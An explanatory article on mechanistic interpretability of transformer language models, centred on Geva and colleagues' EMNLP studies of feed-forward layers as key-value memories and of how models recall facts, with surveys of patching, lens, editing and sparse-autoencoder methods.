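# Mechanistic interpretability of transformers at EMNLP: Geva et al. and successors

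## The parts of a transformer and how researchers study them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network computes its output by examining the network's internal parts. Most of the work now concerns transformers, the kind of network behind large language models. A language model predicts what comes next in a text. Its developers choose the architecture and training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers inside it (the parameters, or weights), and nobody specifies what any of them should do.

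Two much-cited studies in this field appeared at EMNLP, a large annual conference on natural language processing (NLP), the computational study of human language. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020; published at EMNLP in 2021 and usually cited by that year) studied what a transformer's feed-forward layers do. These layers hold most of the parameters, but earlier research had mostly studied attention, the other main component. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied the narrower question of what happens inside a model when it correctly completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple".

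Developers who want to correct a wrong or outdated fact in a model would rather change a few weights than retrain it. To do that, they need some knowledge of where the model stores the fact and how it retrieves it. This knowledge was still incomplete in 2023. Peter Hase and colleagues had shown that editing weights in one place can change a fact that the standard methods locate somewhere else, and Geva and colleagues said this discrepancy motivated their 2023 study. The 2021 paper also mentions privacy, since a unit tied to particular training text could help an outsider work out which documents were in the training data.

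Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compared mechanistic interpretability to reverse engineering a compiled program into readable source code. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, count four current uses of the term. Two are cultural (work from one particular community, or all interpretability research) and two are technical. The narrow technical sense requires a study to find causal mechanisms inside the network, while the broad one includes any description of a model's internals. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, adopt the broad technical sense. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, require a study to engage with the internals and also intervene on them to support a causal claim. By that stricter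 test, the 2023 Geva paper is mechanistic, but most of the 2021 Geva paper is not, because it largely matches internal units to text without altering them.

### From token to prediction

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The models in the 2023 study, GPT-2 (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion), each have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. An embedding matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The model looks up the row for each input token and gets a vector of d numbers, where d is 1,600 in this version of GPT-2.

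In the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", the embedding of the last token, "by", contains nothing about Beats Music. To predict "Apple", the model has to move information from earlier positions to this one, and only attention moves information between positions in the network.

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes three vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. At "by", the head compares the query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, since decoder-only models such as the GPT models don't let a position attend to later ones. The head turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values. An output matrix converts this sum back into d numbers. Elhage and colleagues point out that the queries and keys determine where a head takes information from, while the value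 and output matrices separately determine what it takes and what it writes.

The feed-forward layer (also called the MLP or FFN) comes next and processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that typically widens it to 4d numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to d numbers. A common choice of nonlinear function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The intermediate numbers are the layer's hidden units, or neurons. The 2021 paper treats each hidden unit as a key paired with a value. These keys and values are different from the ones in attention.

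Neither kind of layer replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, so at any one position the vector after layer l is

x(l) = x(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where a(l) is the attention output and m(l) the feed-forward output. (The formula leaves out bias terms and the normalisation steps that rescale vectors along the way.) Researchers call the running vector x the residual stream. In GPT-2 the feed-forward layer takes x(l−1) + a(l) as its input, so it works on whatever attention has just brought in. GPT-J computes the two side by side, both from x(l−1).

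Applying the formula at each layer shows that the vector after the last layer is the token's embedding plus the sum of every attention and feed-forward output at that position. Much of the work on components depends on this property, because it lets a researcher take the sum apart and study one term. Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and carries information between all the layers. A feed-forward layer typically has four times as many hidden units as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model the units in the preceding layers outnumber the dimensions by about 100 to 1. Because so many units share the stream, Elhage and colleagues expect its vectors to be unusually hard to interpret.

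The model takes the vector at "by" after the last layer and multiplies it by an output embedding matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If the model predicts correctly, "Apple" gets the highest probability.

Attention has four d × d matrices, for queries, keys, values and output, or about 4d² parameters per layer. The feed-forward layer has two d × 4d matrices, or 8d² parameters. In the 16-layer model of the 2021 paper, d is 1,024, so each layer has roughly 4.2 million parameters in attention and 8.4 million in the feed-forward part. The paper started from the observation that two thirds of each layer's parameters were in a component whose function hardly anyone had studied. Writing the month after the 2021 conference, Elhage and colleagues left feed-forward layers out of most of their analysis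 because they had made so little progress on them, and called this a major weakness of their work.

### Reading vectors as words

A transformer normally multiplies only the final vector by the output embedding matrix. But every vector in the residual stream has the same length d, as do every layer's output and every hidden unit's set of output weights, so researchers can multiply any of them by that matrix and list the tokens with the highest scores. This method is called vocabulary projection, or the logit lens. In an example from Rai and colleagues, a vector's top tokens are "pancakes", "coffee" and "bread", so it plausibly encodes something about breakfast. The method needs no extra training, and both Geva papers rely on it.

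Projecting the vector at layer l ignores everything that the later layers would have added. That does little harm if the later layers make modest adjustments within a common space, and for GPT-2 the method works reasonably well. For other models it can fail badly. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) projected the layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B on a sample passage and got nothing interpretable before layer 21. With BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token. The projection also systematically favoured some words. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average predictions diverged from the model's real ones by four to five bits, compared with 0.0068 bits between a small and a large Pythia model.

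Belrose and colleagues attribute part of the problem to representational drift. The same information can take a different form at different depths, so a matrix that fits the last layer works poorly on the early ones. Their tuned lens applies a learned linear map and offset to the vector before projecting it. Each layer has its own map and offset, trained so that the projection matches the model's final output as closely as possible. Because the lens is trained, it might use information that the model ignores. To check, they found the directions in the residual stream that most influenced the lens and removed them from the model. Those directions tended to have an outsized influence on the model's output too.

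The 2021 paper calls the assumption of one shared space naive. In layers 1 to 10 of its model, the top word projected from a unit's output weights almost never matched the word following the text that most activated the unit. Projection alone can't distinguish between at least two explanations. The early units may do something other than promote a next word, or they may promote one in a form that the projection distorts.

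Even a clean projection is only correlational evidence. It shows that a vector contains something that lines up with certain words, but not whether the model uses it. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on making these techniques usable by non-experts, explains that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highest at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top token.

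### Deleting and swapping activations

To get causal evidence, a researcher has to change something inside the model and see whether the output changes. The bluntest method is ablation, which removes a component's contribution, for instance by replacing its output with zeros. If the model then stops outputting "Apple", the component was necessary for that answer, at least under those conditions. Attention knockout, which the 2023 Geva paper uses, applies the same idea to the connections between positions.

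Replacing a component's output with zero is arbitrary. The later layers may never have received such an input in training, so the model's output can collapse from general damage even if the component doesn't matter to the task. Replacing the output with its average over many texts is less disruptive, but the average may be a value the component never produces. For example, if a component's outputs are spread evenly around a circle, their average is the centre. Substituting the component's output on another real text avoids this problem.

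Ablation can also understate a component's role, so a small drop after ablation is weak evidence that the component does little. When researchers delete certain attention heads, other heads that are normally less active partly compensate. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cites a measurement in which these backup heads restored about 70% of the lost effect.

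There is a further limit, which activation patching deals with. Suppose that ablating a layer ruins the completion of "The Colosseum is in". The layer might handle the landmark, or it might handle English, or the fact that the sentence is about a location. Patching isolates one of these by comparing two prompts that differ in only one respect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the usual procedure:

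1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its internal activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one.

If the third run gives "Paris", the component carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", rescaled so that 0 means no change from the corrupted run and 1 means full recovery.

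Researchers can also copy activations from the corrupted run into the clean one. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a toy circuit in which C depends on A and B. If C needs both, restoring A alone does not restore the output, but corrupting A alone breaks it. If C needs only one of them, restoring A alone restores the output, and corrupting A alone leaves it intact. An experimenter who tries only one direction can therefore miss parts of the circuit. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that in an idealised model where several components carry the same information, patching any one of them can flip the decision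 even though deleting any one of them changes nothing.

Patching results also depend on how the experimenter corrupts the prompt. Kevin Meng and colleagues had traced factual recall to the early-middle feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model that the 2023 Geva paper also studies. They corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the subject's embeddings. Zhang and Nanda repeated this and saw a clear peak around layer 16, but when they swapped in a different subject instead, the peak was barely noticeable. Noise produced peaks two to five times as high as swapping did. Zhang and Nanda prefer swapping because noise may push the model into states that never occur with ordinary text, though they don't call the original result an illusion.

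Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. For example, comparing a prompt about Angela Merkel's country with one about Joe Biden's will find components that process which politician is named, but will miss any that represent that the answer should be a country, because both prompts ask for one.

### Circuits

Components rarely act alone. One can draw the model as a graph, with components (or features, meaning properties of the input that the activations encode) as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A subgraph responsible for a particular behaviour is usually called a circuit. Researchers generally want a circuit to come close to the full model's performance on the task, though they seldom claim to have found the smallest one that does.

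The standard small example of a circuit is the induction circuit, which Elhage and colleagues found in models with two attention layers. Suppose a text contains "Mr Dursley", split into the tokens "Mr", "D", "urs" and "ley", and later reaches "Mr D" again. One head has recorded, at the position of "urs", that the preceding token was "D". A head in the next layer uses that record to find "urs" and raises its probability as the next token. Neither head could do this alone, so describing only one would not explain the behaviour.

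In a component study, researchers choose a neuron or head and vary the text to learn what it responds to and what it writes. In a circuit study, they start with a task and look for the components that matter for it and how those components connect. Tracing the connections requires a more precise method called path patching, which swaps an activation but lets the change reach only one chosen later component. The 2021 Geva paper is mainly a component study. The 2023 paper is harder to classify because it follows information across layers and positions without listing every head and neuron involved. Rai and colleagues count it as circuit work, but they also include studies of individual components in that category, so the boundary depends partly on how the categories are defined.

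Establishing a circuit takes a good deal of evidence. One well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". When Zhang and Nanda patched the model's attention heads one at a time, every head they flagged belonged to the published circuit, but they found at most one of the three heads that copy the name into the answer, with either probability or logit difference as the metric. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, requires several results together: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. Barez and colleagues warn that even a causally validated mechanism does not automatically give reliable control over the behaviour.

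### EMNLP and its venues

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) publishes the proceedings of EMNLP, the conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing. Both Geva papers appeared in the main conference, which is its most selective part. Findings, a companion publication that began in 2020, publishes papers that reviewers judged sound but the organisers did not choose for the main programme. A separate demonstrations track covers working software, such as LM-Debugger, a 2022 tool by Geva and others for inspecting and altering a model's internal predictions. BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing and interpreting neural networks, has its own proceedings. It first met alongside EMNLP in Brussels in 2018 and still usually meets with EMNLP, though in 2019 it joined the ACL's annual conference. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, it immediately became one of the most popular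 workshops at any ACL conference, and in 2020 the ACL gave interpretability its own track in the main programme.

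## Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

Let K and V be the first and second weight matrices of a feed-forward layer, each arranged with one row per hidden unit, and let f be the nonlinear function between them. Leaving out bias terms, the layer computes the following from its input x:

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

The product x · Kᵀ contains the dot product of x with every row of K. The function f turns each dot product into a memory coefficient mᵢ, and the layer sums the rows of V weighted by these coefficients, so FF(x) = Σ mᵢvᵢ. In 2021 Geva and colleagues called each row of K a key and the matching row of V its value vector. Each key and its value vector make up one memory cell.

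The names come from neural memories, components that other researchers had built to store pairs of vectors and look them up by similarity. A neural memory computes

MN(x) = softmax(x · Kᵀ) · V

The two formulas differ only in the function applied to the dot products. Softmax coefficients sum to one, so a neural memory returns a weighted average of its values. ReLU coefficients have no fixed total, and many are zero.

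In *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory* (2019), Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues had already used this similarity to build a transformer without feed-forward layers. They replaced ReLU with softmax and dropped the biases, which turned the feed-forward layer into attention over a fixed set of vectors. They added these vectors to the keys and values that attention computes from the text, and the resulting models were competitive with ordinary transformers. A lookup over fixed vectors can therefore replace the feed-forward layer, but as Geva and colleagues point out, this doesn't show what an ordinary layer has stored.

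The choice of activation function may affect what a layer can store. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in AI models, reports a 2025 hypothesis that ReLU makes lookup less precise than an exponential function would, and so makes a layer more likely to store several unrelated facts under the same keys.

### A layer with three cells

In this example, vectors have length two, the vocabulary has three tokens (A, B and C), and the output embedding matrix has rows (3, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 3). The input is x = (1, 1) and f is ReLU.

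| Cell | Key | x · key | Coefficient | Value vector | Projected scores for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | 3, 2, 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | (0, 1) | 0, 2, 3 |
| 3 | (−1, −1) | −2 | 0 | (1, −1) | 3, 0, −3 |

The third cell stays inactive because its dot product is negative. The layer outputs (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1), which projects to scores of 3, 4 and 3, so the top token is B. Cells 1 and 3 rank A first and cell 2 ranks C first, but both active cells give B a moderate score and the two scores add up. With softmax instead of ReLU, the coefficients would be about 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and B would still be the top token.

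### What activates a key

The key-value formula also holds for a network with random weights, so it isn't evidence by itself that training stores anything recognisable in the cells. Geva and colleagues tested whether it does, using a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters trained on WikiText-103, a collection of over 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. They sampled ten of the 4,096 cells in each layer.

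For each of these 160 keys, they computed the memory coefficient on every prefix of every training sentence. (The sentence "I love dogs" has three prefixes: "I", "I love" and "I love dogs".) They kept the 25 prefixes with the highest coefficients. Graduate students in NLP then looked for patterns that appeared in at least three of the 25 and labelled each shallow, such as a repeated word, or semantic, such as a shared topic.

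The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted some pattern. Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9 and semantic ones from layer 10 upwards. One key in layer 1 responded to prefixes ending in "substitutes", while a key in layer 16 responded to passages about television shows with no obvious wording in common.

In a second test, which needed no annotators, the researchers deleted one token at a time from the top prefixes of 1,600 keys and measured the change in the coefficient. Deleting the last token changed the coefficient more than deleting the first, but had less effect in the upper layers. That fits the annotators' labels, since a key that responds to a topic should depend less on the final word.

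The annotations have several limitations. Only one student labelled each key, so the rate of agreement between annotators is unknown. A pattern had to appear in only three of the 25 prefixes to count, and the study didn't test how many patterns people would find for random directions. The 25 prefixes are also a tiny share of the inputs that activate a cell. A typical input activates 10% to 50% of the cells in a layer, so an average cell should be active on roughly ten million training prefixes or more. The patterns describe what activates a cell most strongly, which may differ from what it usually responds to.

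### What a value vector writes

If a key detects the phrase "one ship of the", its value vector might assign a high score to "line". To test this, Geva and colleagues compared each value vector's top projected token with the word that followed the key's strongest prefix. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but the match rate rose to 3.5% in later layers, compared with 0.0004% for a random vocabulary token.

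That baseline is very weak, because some words are far more common than others. Guessing "the" every time would be right several per cent of the time on ordinary English text. The results for particular cells are more convincing. The researchers took the 100 value vectors whose projections put the most probability on one token, and 97 of these were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, the top token matched the next word of at least one of the key's 50 strongest prefixes. One vector in layer 15 had "part" as its top token, and this was the next word in 92% of the prefixes, as in "owing in large part". Another favoured "jail" and matched in only 4%. So some upper-layer cells do link a phrase to its next word, but the study doesn't establish this for most cells. (Whether cells also store facts about the world is a separate question, which Damai Dai and colleagues took up in their work on "knowledge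 neurons".)

### How cells and layers combine

On 4,000 sentence prefixes that the model had not trained on, a layer's top token differed from every cell's top token in at least 68% of cases, as in the three-cell example. In the remaining cases, the token was often a common word such as "the" or "of", or the input was very short. Geva and colleagues suggest that individual cells may store predictions for very common patterns, while other predictions require combining many cells.

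Geva et al. also tracked the prediction from layer to layer by projecting the residual stream onto the vocabulary. For about a third of inputs, the model's final prediction was already the top token in the bottom few layers, and the share grew quickly from layer 10. Most of the time, a feed-forward layer left the top token unchanged, even though its own output ranked a different token first. When the top token did change, it rarely changed to the one the layer ranked first, and usually changed to a third token instead.

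The paper conjectured that the layer might "veto" the leading candidate, allowing another to win, but the three-cell example shows that a veto isn't necessary. Suppose the residual stream holds (1, 0), which favours A, and the layer adds (0, 1), which favours C. The sum, (1, 1), favours B, even though the layer gave A a score of zero and lowered no candidate's score.

### From next words to concepts

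In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) tested the veto idea directly. They used the same 16-layer model, which they called WikiLM, and added GPT-2. They analyzed each sub-update mᵢvᵢ, which is one cell's contribution to the layer's output on one input.

Adding a sub-update to x changes the score of a token with output embedding e from e · x to e · x + mᵢ(e · vᵢ). Softmax exponentiates the scores, so before normalisation the sub-update multiplies the token's weight by exp(mᵢ(e · vᵢ)). Cell 1 in the example multiplies A's weight by about 20 and B's by about 7, and leaves C's unchanged. The term e · vᵢ is fixed once training ends, so researchers can rank the whole vocabulary for a value vector without running the model on any text.

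Annotators looked at the 30 highest-ranked tokens for each of 160 value vectors in WikiLM and 120 in the 12-layer GPT-2, and marked concepts that at least four of the tokens shared. One GPT-2 vector had "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda" near the top. This time the study used random vectors with the same mean and spread as a control. In WikiLM, 55.1% of the top tokens belonged to some concept, against 22.7% for random vectors. In GPT-2 the figures were 37% and 16%. Annotators evidently found some patterns in the random vectors, though in WikiLM these were all groups of names. The concepts appeared at every depth, including the lower layers where the 2021 test had found almost no agreement. Lower-layer value vectors may therefore promote a general theme rather than a particular next word.

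Geva and colleagues examined the ten largest sub-updates in each layer on 2,000 Wikipedia sentences, now using a 24-layer GPT-2. They compared cases where the final prediction took first place for good with cases where a leading token lost it. For tokens that took first place for good, the highest score from these sub-updates averaged 8.5 and the lowest averaged −4.9. For tokens that lost first place, the figures were 4.0 and −3.6, with a mean close to zero. The layer therefore barely lowered these tokens overall, and they lost first place because other tokens rose. In the last two or three layers, however, the leading candidate received strongly negative scores. Geva and colleagues traced the extreme scores to fewer than 2% of the value vectors, which promote either very rare or very common words.

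They then manually chose ten value vectors that promote words such as "safe" and "thank", and fixed their coefficients at a high value while GPT-2 continued prompts that tend to produce toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, a relative drop of 47%. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 21.7 to 25.3. When they used an automatic toxicity grader to choose the ten vectors instead, the drop was only 10%. The intervention shows that the projected words can predict what a value vector does to the output when its coefficient is large, but not how the model uses those vectors without intervention.

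A second application used the largest sub-updates in WikiLM to guess when the prediction had settled, so that the model could skip the remaining layers. This saved 20% of the computation and kept the same answer 94.1% of the time, which was about as good as using classifiers trained for the purpose. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) turned the method into *LM-Debugger*, a tool that lets users trace sub-updates in GPT-2 and switch value vectors on or off.

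### Modern models and sparse autoencoders

Many current models use a gated feed-forward layer called SwiGLU, which has a third matrix. If gᵢ is the row of that matrix for cell i, the memory coefficient becomes

mᵢ = (x · gᵢ) × Swish(x · kᵢ)

where Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The layer still outputs Σ mᵢvᵢ, so the key-value reading carries over. But x · gᵢ can be negative, and a cell can then subtract its value vector. In that case the tokens at the top of the projection are the ones that the cell suppresses.

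Many researchers stopped studying individual memory cells because one cell often responds to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network meant to recover these directions. It converts an activation vector into a much larger set of hidden activations, then reconstructs the original vector from them. Training penalises both reconstruction error and having many hidden units active at once. A transcoder has the same structure but is trained to predict a feed-forward layer's output from that layer's input.

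Both have the same two-matrix form as a feed-forward layer. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares the learned features with the cells the model already has. It uses SAEBench, a set of automatic tests for sparse autoencoders, on five models. The scores below are for a middle layer in two of those models. The "random" columns are for feed-forward layers with untrained weights.

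| Test | Gemma-2-2B: autoencoder | Cells | Random | Llama-3.1-8B: autoencoder | Cells | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.846 | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.879 | 0.876 | 0.837 |
| Automatic explanation | 0.782 | 0.710 | 0.679 | 0.817 | 0.751 | 0.656 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.097 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Removing spurious correlations | 0.170 | 0.041 | 0.004 | 0.219 | 0.048 | 0.053 |

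Sparse probing measures whether a few features can detect a concept such as sentiment. For automatic explanation, a language model describes when a feature is active, then uses the description to predict the feature's activity on new text. Absorption measures how much one simple concept is split across several features. The last test measures whether deleting features can stop a classifier that should predict profession, for example, from relying on gender.

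The autoencoders score higher on automatic explanation and on removing spurious correlations, although Ye and colleagues found the spurious-correlation test unstable. The cells do better on absorption. For most scores in the table, the reported uncertainty is larger than the gap between the two methods. Keeping only the ten most active cells on each input raises the explanation score almost to the autoencoders' level, but in Gemma those ten cells account for only 16% of the variance in the layer's output.

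One of the researchers also judged 50 features of each kind from Gemma without knowing their source, and could not interpret 36 of the cells, 35 of the autoencoder features and 23 of the transcoder features. By contrast, the annotators in 2021 found a pattern for every key, but a pattern had to appear in only three of 25 prefixes to count. About two thirds of the transcoder features had no close counterpart among the cells. Ye and colleagues could not tell whether these features were finer divisions of what the cells contain or artifacts of the transcoder.

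The random columns are a bigger problem for the comparison. In Gemma, untrained layers score 0.798 on probing, compared with 0.827 for the trained cells. On automatic explanation, the trained cells are closer to the untrained layer than to the autoencoder. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with randomised weights and found that, in the larger models, explanation scores were close to those for the trained versions. One possible reason is that text is itself sparse, since any given sentence leaves out most words and topics, and a random network may preserve much of that structure. The trained and random models did differ in how much their features depended on single tokens. In trained models this dependence fell in later layers, while in random models the features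 stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze parts of the autoencoder at or near random values and trained the rest. These partly frozen autoencoders scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of editing the model's behaviour. The near-tie that Ye and colleagues found between the cells and autoencoders therefore gives little reason to prefer autoencoders on these tests, but it is also only weak evidence that the cells hold meaningful features.

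### Building the memory in

In an ordinary transformer, the input to a feed-forward layer mixes information from the whole preceding text, and nobody can list all the inputs that a key might receive. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLLM*, removed this difficulty by changing the architecture. Their feed-forward layers receive only the embedding of the current token, x(0), while attention works as usual:

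x(l) = x(l−1) + Attn(x(l−1)) + FF(x(0))

Each layer then has only about 128,000 possible inputs, one for each token in the vocabulary. Developers can compute all the outputs once and store them in a table. In the first layer of a one-billion-parameter version, tokens that activated similar keys formed recognisable groups, such as punctuation marks, personal names and places.

The researchers then halved the contribution of every feed-forward layer. Accuracy fell by 39% on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, but by only 3% on PIQA, which tests physical common sense. They conclude that these layers matter more for recalling information than for reasoning. Their division of tasks into recall and reasoning is debatable. The largest drop, 70%, was on LAMBADA, which they class as recall. But it asks for the last word of a passage and was designed so that the answer depends on the earlier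 sentences.

MemoryLLM also predicts text less well than an ordinary transformer of the same total size. With 737 million parameters each, MemoryLLM had a perplexity of 30.0 on a Wikipedia test set, compared with 25.5 for the ordinary transformer. A hybrid called Flex-MemoryLLM closes most of the gap by letting part of each feed-forward layer read the residual stream again. This suggests that ordinary feed-forward layers use context in ways that a table indexed by single tokens can't reproduce. The layer-16 key for television shows, for example, could not exist in MemoryLLM, because no single token reveals the topic of a passage. *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (2026) instead replaces the feed-forward layer with a memory block whose stored entries, and the transitions between them, can be inspected directly.

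*More Than Memory* (Yang, 2026) questions whether "memory" adequately describes even ordinary feed-forward layers. Yang tested four models on tasks that required finding an answer in a long prompt, multiplying the output of one layer at a time by a factor between 0 and 2. If a layer only supplied useful stored information, weakening it should hurt performance. In seven of eight combinations of model and task, removing the last feed-forward layer's output made the model favour the correct answer more strongly, and doubling it had the opposite effect. Other layers helped, and 60% of all layers changed role between questions that repeated the wording of the answer passage and questions that did not.

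These experiments test finding information in a prompt, so a layer that hinders this task may still store facts that the model needs for other tasks. The last layer's role also varies. On questions about real documents, one model did better whether Yang removed or doubled that layer's output.

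## How a model recalls a fact

To complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", a model must have that association in its weights in some form. Before 2023, two groups had located facts like this in feed-forward layers. Both supported their claims by editing those layers and checking that the model's answers changed. A third group then found that such edits also work in places where the fact does not seem to be stored.

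### Locating facts and editing them

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for individual memory cells that express a fact. They used BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in blanks, with prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". For each cell, they raised the memory coefficient in steps from zero to its normal value and added up how strongly the probability of the correct answer responded at each step. They called a cell a knowledge neuron if its total was high for most of the differently worded prompts for the same fact.

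Each fact had 4.1 knowledge neurons on average, though the researchers had adjusted the cut-off to get between two and five. Most were in the top layers. Setting their coefficients to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29%, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Changing neurons chosen only for being highly active shifted it by less than 2%. So knowledge neurons influence the answer, but the correct answer keeps most of its probability without them. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.2 knowledge neurons on average, so some of these neurons may respond to the relation in general.

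Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used causal tracing, the version of activation patching that adds noise to the subject's embeddings. Across 1,000 facts, such as the location of the Space Needle, the noise lowered GPT-2's probability for the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the last subject token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle feed-forward layers look up facts about the subject at its last token, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the last position in the prompt.

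To test this, they wrote new facts into a single feed-forward layer with a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Let W be the layer's second matrix, arranged so that a vector k of memory coefficients gives the output Wk. ROME takes the coefficients k\* that the subject's last token produces, averaged over several contexts, and searches for an output v\* that makes the model give the new answer. It then replaces W with

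Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. The matrix C describes how coefficients vary together in ordinary text, and including it limits the edit's effect on other inputs. ROME therefore uses the pattern of coefficients across the whole layer, whereas Dai and colleagues worked with a few cells. On one standard test, 99.8% of ROME's edits produced the new answer, but so did 99.6% of edits made by ordinary fine-tuning of one layer.

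If causal tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers it identifies. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J. Tracing located many of them outside layers 4 to 9, where standard methods edit. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero in most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

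ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there were few failures for causal tracing to predict. But this also undermines the argument from editing, because if an edit works in almost any layer, its success in one layer is not evidence that the fact was stored there.

### Blocking attention to the subject and the relation

Geva and colleagues studied how information moves through a model as it recalls a fact. They took prompts from Meng and colleagues' CounterFact dataset and kept only those that each model answered correctly, which left 1,209 for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J.

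Their main method, attention knockout, changes the mask inside each attention head. A head computes its attention weights as

A = softmax(QKᵀ/√(d/H) + M)

where Q and K hold the queries and keys, H is the number of heads and M is the mask. The entry M(r, c) is normally −∞ if position c comes after position r, and zero otherwise. Softmax turns −∞ into a weight of zero, so no position can read from a later one. To stop r from reading an earlier position c as well, the researchers set M(r, c) to −∞ in every head of the chosen layer. In the Beats Music prompt, r is the position of "by", and c covers either "Beats Music" or "is owned". They blocked nine consecutive layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J.

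Blocking the subject in the middle-upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other positions cut it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to receive information about the relation before information about the subject.

Part of the 60% has nothing to do with the subject. These models depend heavily on the first position in the prompt, whatever token is there, and in many prompts that token belongs to the subject. When Geva and colleagues left the first position visible, blocking the rest of the subject cut the probability by at most 40%. When they left only one subject token visible, the model usually still made the same prediction if that token was the last one, but the probability typically fell by 50% to 100% if it was any other.

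### Subject enrichment

At the last subject token, "Music", the model has access to the whole name but nothing after it, so its computation there cannot depend on which fact the rest of the prompt is about. When Geva and colleagues projected the residual stream at this position onto the vocabulary, the top tokens for "Iron Man" in layer 40 of GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark".

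To measure this across subjects, they collected Wikipedia paragraphs that mention each subject and removed common words and short fragments, leaving about 1,150 candidate tokens per subject for GPT-2. The attributes rate is the share of the 50 highest-ranked tokens that appear among the candidates. At the last subject token, this rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the other positions they checked. The average of the subject's token embeddings scored 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J, so most of the enrichment happens inside the network.

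The measure is lenient because it counts any uncommon word from the retrieved paragraphs. Related words also may not describe the subject correctly. GPT-2's top tokens for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, include "Indonesia" but also "Bangkok" and "Thailand".

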